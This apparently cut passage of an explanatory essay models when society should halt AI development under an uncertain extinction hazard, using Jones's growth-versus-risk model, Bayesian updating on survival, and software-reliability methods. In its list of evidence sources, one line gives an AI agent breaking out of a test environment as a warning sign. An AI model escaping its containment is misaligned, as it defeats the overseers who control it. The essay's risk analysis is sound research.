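# Learning about an uncertain AI hazard rate while the technology runs

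## What is the decision, and what about it is unknown?

Some technologies bring benefits for as long as people use them but carry a danger that nobody can measure beforehand. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most discussed example. It may greatly speed up economic growth and medical research, and many researchers think it may also cause human extinction. A planner acting for society faces a stopping problem, which means choosing when to end a risky activity as evidence comes in. Stopping early gives up benefits, while waiting risks extinction, after which nobody is left to stop.

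Choosing when to halt the technology would be a fairly ordinary economics problem if the planner knew how dangerous it was, and economists have solved versions of that problem. It is harder because the planner doesn't know. Each year without disaster, each near miss and each research finding changes the estimate of the danger, and with it the best date to halt. Work on the problem draws on the economics of AI risk, the theory of experimentation, the study of irreversible investments, the economics of climate tipping points, and philosophical work on what survivors may infer from having survived.

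### The arithmetic of hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write λ for the hazard rate and S for the probability of having survived so far. In a short interval dt the world loses a fraction λ·dt of whatever survival probability it still has, so dS/dt = −λS. The solution is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard rate from the start up to time t.

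Adding up a hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, which is larger than the probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month lasting a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened before. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows, and a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

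The 1 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has suggested capping the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1 percent a month. A company that stayed exactly at that cap for ten years would have a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which means a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Any constant hazard rate, however small, eventually brings the probability of survival down to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a long future is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, so the hazard rate has to fall toward zero fast enough. A rate that falls in proportion to 1/t is too slow, because the cumulative hazard still grows without limit.

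### When to stop if the hazard is known

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out the best-known model of a planner who knows the danger. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, running AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by exp(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves a survival probability of exp(−δT), where δ is the yearly hazard. The planner picks T once. All the growth and all the risk then arrive immediately, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. If a year at consumption c yields utility u(c), and death yields zero, expected welfare is proportional to

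exp(−δT) · u(c₀·exp(gT)),

with c₀ for consumption today. Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the choice of T.

To find the best T, take the logarithm and differentiate. The result is −δ + g·c·u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. Running longer pays while this is positive, that is, while

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

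The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is valued at roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so v rises while the AI runs. The planner should stop when v reaches g/δ.

How long v takes to reach its target depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. If g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, the target is 10. With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of c/c₀, so the logarithm must reach 4. That requires consumption to rise about 55-fold, which takes 40 years of running the technology. The probability of survival is then exp(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of ending humanity.

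Relative risk aversion is the standard measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value, and logarithmic utility implies that it is 1. If it is 2 instead, utility has an upper limit and the formula becomes v = 7c/c₀ − 1. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years at 10 percent annual growth.

| Relative risk aversion | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Years of running | Chance of extinction |
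|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

All three rows assume a hazard of 1 percent a year. At 2 percent, the target g/δ drops to 5, below the starting value of 6, and the planner should never switch the AI on in any of the three rows. With logarithmic utility and 10 percent growth, Jones's rule is to run the AI for T = 1/δ − 60 years. That gives 140 years at a hazard of 0.5 percent, 40 years at 1 percent, under 7 years at 1.5 percent, and zero from about 1.67 percent upward. An increase of little more than one percentage point in the yearly hazard therefore changes the optimal choice from running AI for over a century to never starting it. Jones concedes that the values for δ are "completely made up".

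Other parts of the model are also open to dispute. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) spreads the risk over time and lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI. These changes cut the best running time from 37 years to 15 in the case where they mattered most. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lets the hazard rise with consumption and still finds that a planner with risk aversion above 1 tolerates very little hazard, however much AI speeds up growth.

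The prospect of longer lives makes a much higher risk acceptable. In a second model by Jones, a planner with risk aversion of 2 would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, that limit rises to 29 percent, because years of life gained and years of life lost are in the same units. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive and finds a far higher limit. If they have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 with an AI that cures ageing, then launching it increases their life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97 percent.

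These are mostly disagreements about what is at stake and for whom. They can greatly raise or lower the acceptable hazard, but we still need to know what the actual hazard is.

### State hazard and step hazard

A single δ also doesn't distinguish the danger of operating a technology at a given level (state hazard) from the danger of moving to a higher one (step hazard). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. The chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. By contrast, taking twice as long over a step does not generally make it twice as dangerous.

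Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts both into one formula. Let F be the capability of the best AI system and K the stock of safety knowledge. Then

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · exp(−K).

The term h(F) is the state hazard, which accrues for every month spent at capability F. The term with k(F) is the step hazard, which accrues only while capability rises. Leaving safety knowledge aside, a given rise in capability adds the same total step hazard whether it takes one year or ten, but a slower rise adds more state hazard. If developers freeze capability, the step hazard stops and the state hazard continues. Gan's baseline scenario assumes that the two contribute equally to the total danger, but nobody has measured the split.

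Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that Jones's δ behaves like a step hazard, although it looks like a state hazard because it is a rate per year of running. T determines both growth and risk, so the survival probability can be rewritten as (c/c₀) raised to the power −δ/g. The danger therefore stops when growth stops, and with Jones's numbers each doubling of consumption reduces the remaining survival probability by about 7 percent, however long the doubling takes.

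That last feature is a strong assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which standing still is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, staying at today's level leaves its state hazard in place indefinitely, and further development might end that hazard sooner. So "halting" AI can mean freezing capability, which ends only the step hazard, or it can mean ending the state hazard too, which would require switching off the dangerous systems already in use or making them safe.

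### What changes when nobody knows the hazard

Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of Jones's cut-off. At the low end, the economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years, but takes the longer-run risk seriously. Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI ‘could kill all humans’* that a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. A 10 percent chance over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.05 percent a year, and under logarithmic utility Jones's rule would then allow about 35 years of running the technology.

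In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. If that risk is spread over less than 42 years, the average hazard is above 1.67 percent a year, and under the same rule the technology should never be started. The AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75 percent risk over an 18-month sprint to AI that outperforms top human experts, which is a hazard of about 92 percent a year.

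Averaging the estimates and putting the average into the formula is sensible for a risk that strikes once, at a fixed date, with no news beforehand. A technology that runs for years is different, because the planner can change course when the estimate changes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used a method related to averaging to study safety spending against a one-time extinction risk. Jones drew that risk from anywhere between 0 and 2 percent, along with other uncertain inputs, and found that the best level of spending averaged more than 8 percent of GDP.

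Evidence about the hazard can come from four places:

- Survival evidence is the bare fact that the technology has run for some time without catastrophe. A very dangerous technology would probably not have got this far, so survival lowers the expected hazard, meaning the average of the possible hazard rates weighted by current belief in each.
- A warning is a non-fatal event that is more likely if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment.
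- Research during a pause may reveal how dangerous the technology is before anyone runs it further.
- The record of earlier versions shows how weaker systems behaved, which helps to the extent that the next system resembles them.

How much we can infer from an uneventful record depends on the kind of hazard. Ten uneventful years at one level of capability are good evidence about the risk in an eleventh year at that level, but much weaker evidence about the risk at the next level, which nobody has reached yet.

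### A two-state example

A small example shows why knowing the average hazard is not enough to decide whether to halt the technology. Suppose welfare is 1 a year if the technology is halted, 1.2 a year while it runs, and 0 after extinction. The planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year. With probability 10 percent, the technology is dangerous and causes extinction at a constant hazard of 10 percent a year; otherwise it is safe. The planner can't tell which. Halting permanently ends both the danger and the extra 0.2 of welfare, whereas in Jones's model survivors keep their gains.

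A steady benefit of w a year, discounted at rate r and exposed to a hazard λ, is worth w/(r + λ), because the chance of surviving to enjoy it falls exponentially, as the discount factor does. Halting at once is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50. Running a safe technology forever is worth 1.2/0.02 = 60, and running a dangerous one forever is worth 1.2/0.12 = 10. A planner who thinks the technology has a 90% chance of being safe, and never stops it, can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55, which is more than halting is worth.

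The expected hazard at the outset is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent a year. If the planner instead knew that the hazard was exactly 1 percent a year, running forever would be worth 1.2/0.03 = 40, which is worse than halting. A shorter run wouldn't help, because each year would add 0.2 but carry a 1 percent chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 0.5. The same expected hazard leads to opposite decisions because a known 1 percent hazard, repeated every year, eventually kills everyone, while in the two-state example there is a 90 percent chance that no danger exists.

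Better information would still help. A planner who learned the truth on the first day would run a safe technology and halt a dangerous one, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. Never stopping gives 55, so in this example no warning, pause or research programme can be worth more than 4, or about four years of welfare at the halted level.

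## How much does each year of survival lower the estimated hazard?

In the two-state example, a dangerous technology has a 63 percent chance of causing extinction within ten years, so surviving ten years is evidence that the technology is safe. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the revision.

### Updating on survival

Bayes's rule multiplies the prior belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. A technology with a constant hazard λ gets through t years with probability exp(−λt), so

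belief in λ after t years ∝ prior belief in λ × exp(−λt),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The planner then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. Survival leaves the true hazard where it was and changes only the planner's estimate of it.

In the two-state example, a safe technology always survives and a dangerous one survives t years with probability exp(−0.1t). Surviving t years therefore multiplies the odds of danger (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety) by exp(−0.1t). The odds start at 1 to 9. After ten years of survival they are about 1 to 24, which is a 3.9 percent probability of danger and an expected hazard of 0.39 percent a year. After 40 years they are about 1 to 491, and the expected hazard is 0.02 percent a year.

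Most people would also give some credence to hazards between zero and 10 percent. A convenient way to do this is the gamma distribution, which spreads belief over all positive hazards in proportion to λ^(α−1)·exp(−βλ). Its average is α/β. Multiplying it by exp(−λt) only adds t to β, so after t years without catastrophe

expected hazard = α/(β + t).

Averaging exp(−λt) over the prior gives the probability, as judged at the outset, of surviving that long:

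S(t) = (β/(β + t))^α.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used the gamma distribution to study software that has never failed. In their more general version, x failures in t hours add x to the first parameter and t to the second. A gamma prior is much like an earlier record of α failures in β years. A planner with a Gamma(10, 1000) prior is like someone who has already seen ten catastrophes in a thousand years, so another 40 years without one barely change the estimate. With Gamma(0.1, 10), the earlier record is only ten years long, and 40 years without a catastrophe make it five times as long.

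### Only an unsure planner learns

There is an exact rule for how fast the estimate falls. Let m be the expected hazard and w the current belief in some particular hazard λ. Over a short interval dt, a world with that hazard survives with probability 1 − λ·dt, while the average survival probability is 1 − m·dt. Bayes's rule multiplies w by the ratio of the two, which is about 1 − (λ − m)·dt. Belief in hazards above the average shrinks, and belief in hazards below it grows. Adding up the effect on the expected hazard gives

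dm/dt = −(average of λ² − m²) = −variance of λ.

During survival, the expected hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the planner's current belief about the hazard. A planner who is certain that the hazard is 1 percent a year has zero variance, so their estimate will still be 1 percent after a thousand years of survival. In the two-state example, the initial variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.0009, so the expected hazard initially falls by 0.09 percentage points a year.

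The four priors below all have an expected hazard of 1 percent a year. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how unsure the planner is at the start.

| Prior | Standard deviation at start | Expected hazard after 10 years | After 40 years | After 100 years | Chance of surviving the first 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(10, 1000) | 0.32% | 0.99% | 0.96% | 0.91% | 68% |
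| Gamma(1, 100) | 1.0% | 0.91% | 0.71% | 0.50% | 71% |
| Gamma(0.1, 10) | 3.2% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.09% | 85% |
| Two-state example | 3.0% | 0.39% | 0.02% | 0.00005% | 90% |

After 40 years of the same evidence, the highest estimate is almost 50 times the lowest. Anyone who argues that a technology is safe because it has a long safe record is therefore relying heavily on a prior, whether or not they state it.

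The last two rows start with almost the same variance but end with very different expected hazards. In the two-state example, the hazard is either 10 percent or zero. A technology with a 10 percent hazard has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 40 years, so surviving that long is strong evidence that the hazard is zero. The gamma prior also allows hazards such as half a percent, and 40 years of survival is only weak evidence against those. Its expected hazard eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. When the hazard is constant, that chance equals the prior probability that the hazard is exactly zero, which is 90 percent in the two-state example and zero under any gamma prior.

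All of these calculations treat survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because nobody could have observed the alternative.

### What a quiet record can rule out

Classical statistics can put an upper bound on the hazard without a prior. If the hazard is λ per year, the probability of T years without an event is exp(−λT), which is below 5 percent when λT is above about 3. So T quiet years rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only hazards above about 3/T per year.

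This bound is weak for the hazards that matter here. Forty years without a catastrophe rule out hazards above 7.5 percent a year, but ruling out hazards above 1.67 percent, Jones's cut-off for never starting the technology, would take about 180 years. The bound of 3/T is also only an upper limit, and the hazard could be anywhere below it, including zero.

A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, treating every hazard rate as equally likely, reaches the same bound. Littlewood and Strigini used this prior to represent ignorance, though they thought it rather unrealistic. It implies that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting another t hours. On this evidence alone, the system has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so 40 years of survival would justify even odds on another 40.

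### What reliability engineers found

Engineers have faced this problem for decades because regulators require extremely low failure rates. The most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for critical systems in civil aircraft. Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and nobody can calculate beforehand how often those mistakes will cause a failure.

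Under the flat prior, an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered an even chance of lasting a million hours after a test of only a thousand. To reach that, the assessor would need to have given the system nearly even odds of lasting a million hours before the test began, so almost all of the final confidence would come from the prior.

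Testing many copies of a very reliable system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. We can't shorten the wait this way for an extinction hazard, because there is only one world to observe.

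Testing can support more modest targets. The software protecting Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to have a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 each time the reactor needed it. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. A review of the whole plant showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and later testing supported this less strict target. It takes 4,602 consecutive successes to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence.

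For the most demanding requirements, the conclusion has to depend mostly on the prior, which is a problem if nobody can fully justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to get around this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the conservative method to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to give 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, which is the 3/T rule with miles in place of years. Strigini (2021) put this at 12.5 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. The conservative method requires 69 million miles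 if the assessor is 90 percent sure before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent sure.

Both figures follow from the two-state update. The least favourable prior puts all the assessor's confidence exactly on the target rate and all the doubt just above the human rate. An assessor who is 90 percent sure starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safer rate and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 percent sure, so the odds must grow by a factor of 2.1. The two rates differ by about 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, so this takes ln(2.1)/(1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles. Starting from 10 percent, the odds must grow by a factor of 171.

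A small doubt can account for nearly all of the expected hazard. In an example from Strigini (2025), a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million has a 90 percent chance of being right, and there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The expected probability of failure is then about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the claim. Such doubts are reasonable even after a thorough assessment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where earlier assessments were badly wrong.

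Early safe operation quickly removes the worst of this doubt. In the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses and can say nothing more. In the least favourable case, the remaining 1 percent of the probability is on a system that always fails, so the expected failure probability is just over 1 percent. After only 50 successful uses, the least favourable figure is 0.057 percent, because a system that nearly always fails would have failed by then. Further successes barely lower it. It never falls below 0.05 percent, the once-in-2,000 rate in the expert's original claim, unless the expert assigns some prior probability to the system having no faults.

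*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from that kind of belief. Its assessor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a system is perfectly safe and has no idea how dangerous it is otherwise. After any period of safe operation, the probability of getting safely through a further period five times as long is at least 94 percent. This is the two-state example without the assumption that a dangerous technology has a hazard of 10 percent a year. After ten years of survival, the hazard that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 50 is about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate the world would probably survive the first ten years but not the 50 after them. With the example's hazard of 10 percent, the chance of surviving those 50 years is 96 percent.

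Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question, such as the expected failure rate, can give over-optimistic answers to another, such as the chance that the rate is below some limit. Incomplete records can also make a cautious assessment too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. An assessor who tries to use such logs conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

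### If the hazard does not stay constant

The analysis so far assumes that the hazard is unknown but fixed. Butler and Finelli make the same assumption, and note that a changing failure rate makes the problem harder because the tester then has to estimate a whole curve rather than a single rate. Survival up to time t is evidence only about the cumulative hazard H(t). It bears on next year's hazard only if the planner has some reason to think next year will resemble the past.

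If each possible hazard follows its own path over time, the rule for the expected hazard gains a term:

dm/dt = average rate at which the possible hazards are rising − variance of λ.

Survival lowers the estimate only if the second term is larger than the first. Suppose that in the two-state example the dangerous technology's hazard starts at 10 percent a year and rises by 2 percentage points every year. The planner gives a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, so at the start the worsening raises the expected hazard by 0.2 points a year and learning lowers it by 0.09. The expected hazard climbs for a little over two years, even as the planner grows more confident that the technology is safe, and reaches about 1.13 percent before it starts to fall.

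Repairs lower the hazard, though usually by less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 hours after 6,380 hours of testing and 1,054 hours after 74,364 hours. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes less of the danger. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and in a safety-critical system there is no limit to how much worse that could make things.

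If the danger comes from each use rather than each year, growth in use also matters, because the same amount of use then takes less time. In the 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues, safe operation supports a further period five times as long only if the number of vehicles stays the same. If the fleet grows linearly from zero, it completes that much further driving in 1.45 times the length of the past record. If use doubles every year, it does so in about 2.6 years, however long the record is.

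Successive years may also not be independent tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence significantly changed the conclusions.

A new version of the technology is harder to deal with than any of these, and each new AI system is usually more capable than the last. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's safety record carries over to an updated version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million safe miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further testing. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80 percent about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. More driving by the old version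 would not remove the 20 percent doubt, because that doubt is about whether the new version is as safe as the old one.

The same thing happens in the two-state example. Suppose the technology has run for 40 years, the expected hazard has fallen to 0.02 percent a year, and developers then move to a higher level of capability. The planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the new level is exactly as dangerous as the old one, and a 20 percent chance that the old record is irrelevant and the original 1 percent applies again. The expected hazard at the new level is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.22 percent a year. This is more than ten times the expected hazard just before the move, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the old record is irrelevant.

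## When should the technology stop if survival is the only evidence?

Suppose the hazard is constant and the planner's only evidence about it is survival. With no warnings or research results, the only event that could reveal the danger is extinction.

### Only one history leaves anyone to decide

By any future date, either humanity is extinct or nothing has happened. If humanity survives to year 10, the planner will have learned only that it survived, so they can work out today what they will believe then. In the two-state example, they will put the probability of danger at 3.9 percent. They can therefore decide now what to do in year 10 and in every other year. The best plan is a stopping date, which may be today, some later year, or never.

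A planner who reaches year 10 and redoes the calculation will choose the same stopping date, because the first calculation already allowed for ten years of survival, so being free to change the plan later adds no value. In the two-state example, never stopping is worth 55 whether or not the planner revises their beliefs along the way. Survival evidence therefore adds nothing, whereas learning on the first day which state is true would add 4.

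*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) applies the same reasoning to several players who try out a risky technology, such as a new drug or drilling method. The first breakdown reveals that the technology is bad, and the players return to a safe alternative, which they could not do after extinction. Until a breakdown occurs, each player can forecast exactly what they will believe at every later date, so the problem becomes deterministic.

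With a constant hazard, every year without a catastrophe makes the technology look safer, so surviving another year never gives the planner a reason to halt. By contrast, when an oil company drills in a new region, each dry hole makes success look less likely, and after enough of them the company gives up.

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, show that hearing no news moves the belief toward the point where one should stop if the possible news is good, and away from it if the possible news is bad. They give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after fires on Boeing's 787 raised suspicions about that plane's lithium-ion batteries. Airbus could do this because the fires were visible and did not destroy Airbus.

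*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) separates the choice of which project to use from the choice of which to study. When only bad news can arrive, an agent who uses and studies the same risky project also grows more optimistic while none arrives, and continues indefinitely. Caution can be valuable when later evidence may give us reason to stop, as *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues, but survival alone never gives us such a reason.

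### Halt at once or never

Let b be the extra welfare per year from running the technology, W the value of a world that has halted it, and m the expected hazard given survival so far. Running for a short extra time dt gains b·dt and loses W with probability m·dt. The extra time is worth it while

b > m·W.

In the two-state example, b is 0.2 and W is 50. Running the technology for a moment longer is therefore worthwhile only if the expected hazard is below 0.4 percent a year, and it starts at 1 percent.

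In most stopping problems, the planner would stop when the two sides become equal. Here that would be a mistake. The expected hazard falls to 0.4 percent after 9.8 years of survival, and the two sides are equal then because running has just become worthwhile. The expected value of running for T years and then halting is

55 − 9·exp(−0.02T) + 4·exp(−0.12T).

| Years of running before the halt | Expected value |
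|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 49.1 |
| 10 | 48.8 |
| 20 | 49.3 |
| 28 | 50.0 |
| 40 | 51.0 |
| 100 | 53.8 |
| Never halt | 55.0 |

The worst plan is to halt after 9.8 years, so a ten-year trial is nearly the worst choice. It carries a 6.3 percent chance of extinction, and if the world survives, the planner shuts down a technology that looks safer than it did at the start. Any trial shorter than 28 years is worse than never switching the technology on.

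The same argument works for any falling expected hazard, as long as b and W stay constant. If m·W starts above b, each extra year of running lowers the value of the plan until m·W falls to b, and raises it after that. If m·W starts below b, each extra year raises the value from the beginning. In both cases, the planner should halt either at once or never. Bonatti and Hörner find the same for cooperating players, who either never use the risky technology or use it from the start until it breaks down.

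A later stopping date can be best only if the planner knows of a reason for it at the start. For example, the benefits might run out, or the hazard might be due to rise. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology is harmless for its first ten years and has a hazard of 10 percent a year after that. The planner then learns nothing from surviving the first ten years. In this example, a 30 percent chance of danger is too high to accept, so the planner should run the technology for the ten safe years and then stop.

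### How much danger is acceptable at the start

If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, running it forever is worth 60(1 − p) + 10p, or 60 − 50p. When p is 20 percent, this equals the value of halting. A planner who looked only at the next instant would compare a gain of 0.2 a year with an expected loss of 0.1 × p × 50, and would halt whenever p was above 4 percent.

Between 4 and 20 percent, running the technology brings losses in the early years, while the danger is still a serious possibility, and gains later if the technology has proved safe. The short-sighted planner halts it and misses the later gains. Because a halted technology produces no survival evidence, the planner never finds a reason to restart it.

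Keller and Rady derive both cut-offs for breakdowns that people survive. Let s be the yearly cost of choosing the safe option, h the cost of a breakdown, r the discount rate and λ the hazard of a bad technology. For a single decision-maker, running is worthwhile below

p = (r + λ)·s / ((r·h + s)·λ),

while someone who ignored the future would stop at p = s/(λ·h). With s = 0.2 and h = 50, the value of the halted world, these come to exactly 20 and 4 percent. In their model, people who have suffered a breakdown avoid further ones by choosing to switch back. After extinction there is nobody to make that choice, but there can be no second extinction either, so the arithmetic is the same.

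The long-run cut-off depends little on how fast a dangerous technology kills. In the two-state example, it simplifies to (1 + r/λ)/6. If the dangerous hazard is 100 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the planner should still run the technology when the probability that it is dangerous is as high as 17 percent, while the short-sighted cut-off falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent. A dangerous technology will almost certainly kill a planner who never stops, whether it takes one year or ten, so the chance that the technology is dangerous matters most.

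This policy is bold because, at the 20 percent cut-off, the planner accepts a one-in-five chance of eventual extinction in exchange for a one-fifth increase in welfare. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than losing 50 units of welfare can replace W with a larger number, which lowers both cut-offs.

### Why an uncertain hazard is better than a known one

Running forever is worth 55 in the two-state example but only 40 if the hazard is known to be 1 percent, because the value of running forever, 1.2/(r + λ), is convex in λ (its graph bends upward). Lowering the hazard from 1 percent to zero raises the value from 40 to 60. Raising it from 1 percent to 10 percent, a change nine times as large, lowers the value only from 40 to 10. Spreading belief over high and low hazards therefore increases the average value.

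The cases below are the four priors from the previous section and a fifth in which the hazard is known. All five start with an expected hazard of 1 percent a year.

| Belief about the hazard | Value of running forever | Known hazard with the same value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 40.0 | 1.00% | Halt at once |
| Gamma(10, 1000) | 40.4 | 0.97% | Halt at once |
| Gamma(1, 100) | 43.4 | 0.77% | Halt at once |
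| Gamma(0.1, 10) | 51.8 | 0.32% | Never halt |
| Two-state example | 55.0 | 0.18% | Never halt |

The planner should run the technology when the third column is below 0.4 percent. Under Gamma(0.1, 10), never halting is the best choice, even though it makes extinction certain eventually. Extinction would probably come so late that it counts for little at a discount rate of 2 percent. Someone who gives the distant future more weight may reach the opposite conclusion from the same beliefs about the hazard.

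Economists use the same mathematics to value benefits centuries away when they don't know the right interest rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that they should average the discount factors, not the rates. A discount factor is what a dollar received t years from now is worth today, which is exp(−rt) at a constant rate r. At high rates, distant dollars are worth almost nothing today, so those rates contribute little to the average. The effective rate therefore falls toward the lowest possible rate as t grows.

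*Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) illustrates this with three equally likely rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent. The effective rate starts at 2 percent and, by the formula, falls to about 1.4 percent after 100 years and 1.15 percent after 200.

If we replace interest rates with hazard rates, Weitzman's formula for the weights becomes Bayes's rule for a planner who has survived to time t. Weitzman also found that the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates, and the expected hazard falls by the same rule while the planner survives. In the two-state example, the planner's discount rate starts at 3 percent, with 2 percent for time and 1 percent for the danger, and falls toward 2 percent. If the hazard were known to be 1 percent, the rate would stay at 3 percent.

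Weitzman's argument led to a dispute because two ways of handling an uncertain interest rate seemed equally reasonable but gave opposite answers. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?*, resolved it by assuming that people choose their consumption plans optimally, and the long-run rate still declined to its lowest possible value. The dispute does not affect hazards, because the ordinary rules of probability allow only one way to take the average: the chance of being alive at a given date is the average of exp(−λt).

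P. D. Sozou applied the idea directly to hazards in 1998. An animal that stores food may lose it to a raider, and may not know how often raiders come. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives Sozou's formula for averaging over the possible hazards. If belief about the hazard follows a gamma prior with α = 1 and an average of k, the value of stored food falls as 1/(1 + kt) instead of exponentially. Weitzman cites experiments in which people discount the future at declining rates.

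A planner may also be unsure which prior to use. Suppose three advisers all use α = 1, with average hazards of 1, 2 and 3 percent, and the planner trusts them equally. In the long run, this kind of mixture, which Anchugina and colleagues studied, behaves like a single prior with an average hazard of about 1.64 percent. All three priors continue to affect the result because each allows for hazards close to zero.

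### Adding learning to Jones's rule

In Jones's model, the value of a year of life, v, rises while the AI runs, which gives the planner a reason to stop eventually. But learning lowers the expected hazard over the same period, which is a reason to continue.

Jones treats the hazard as known, but adding survival evidence takes only one substitution. The survival probability exp(−δT) becomes the average over the planner's prior, and running longer pays while

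v(c) < g/m(T),

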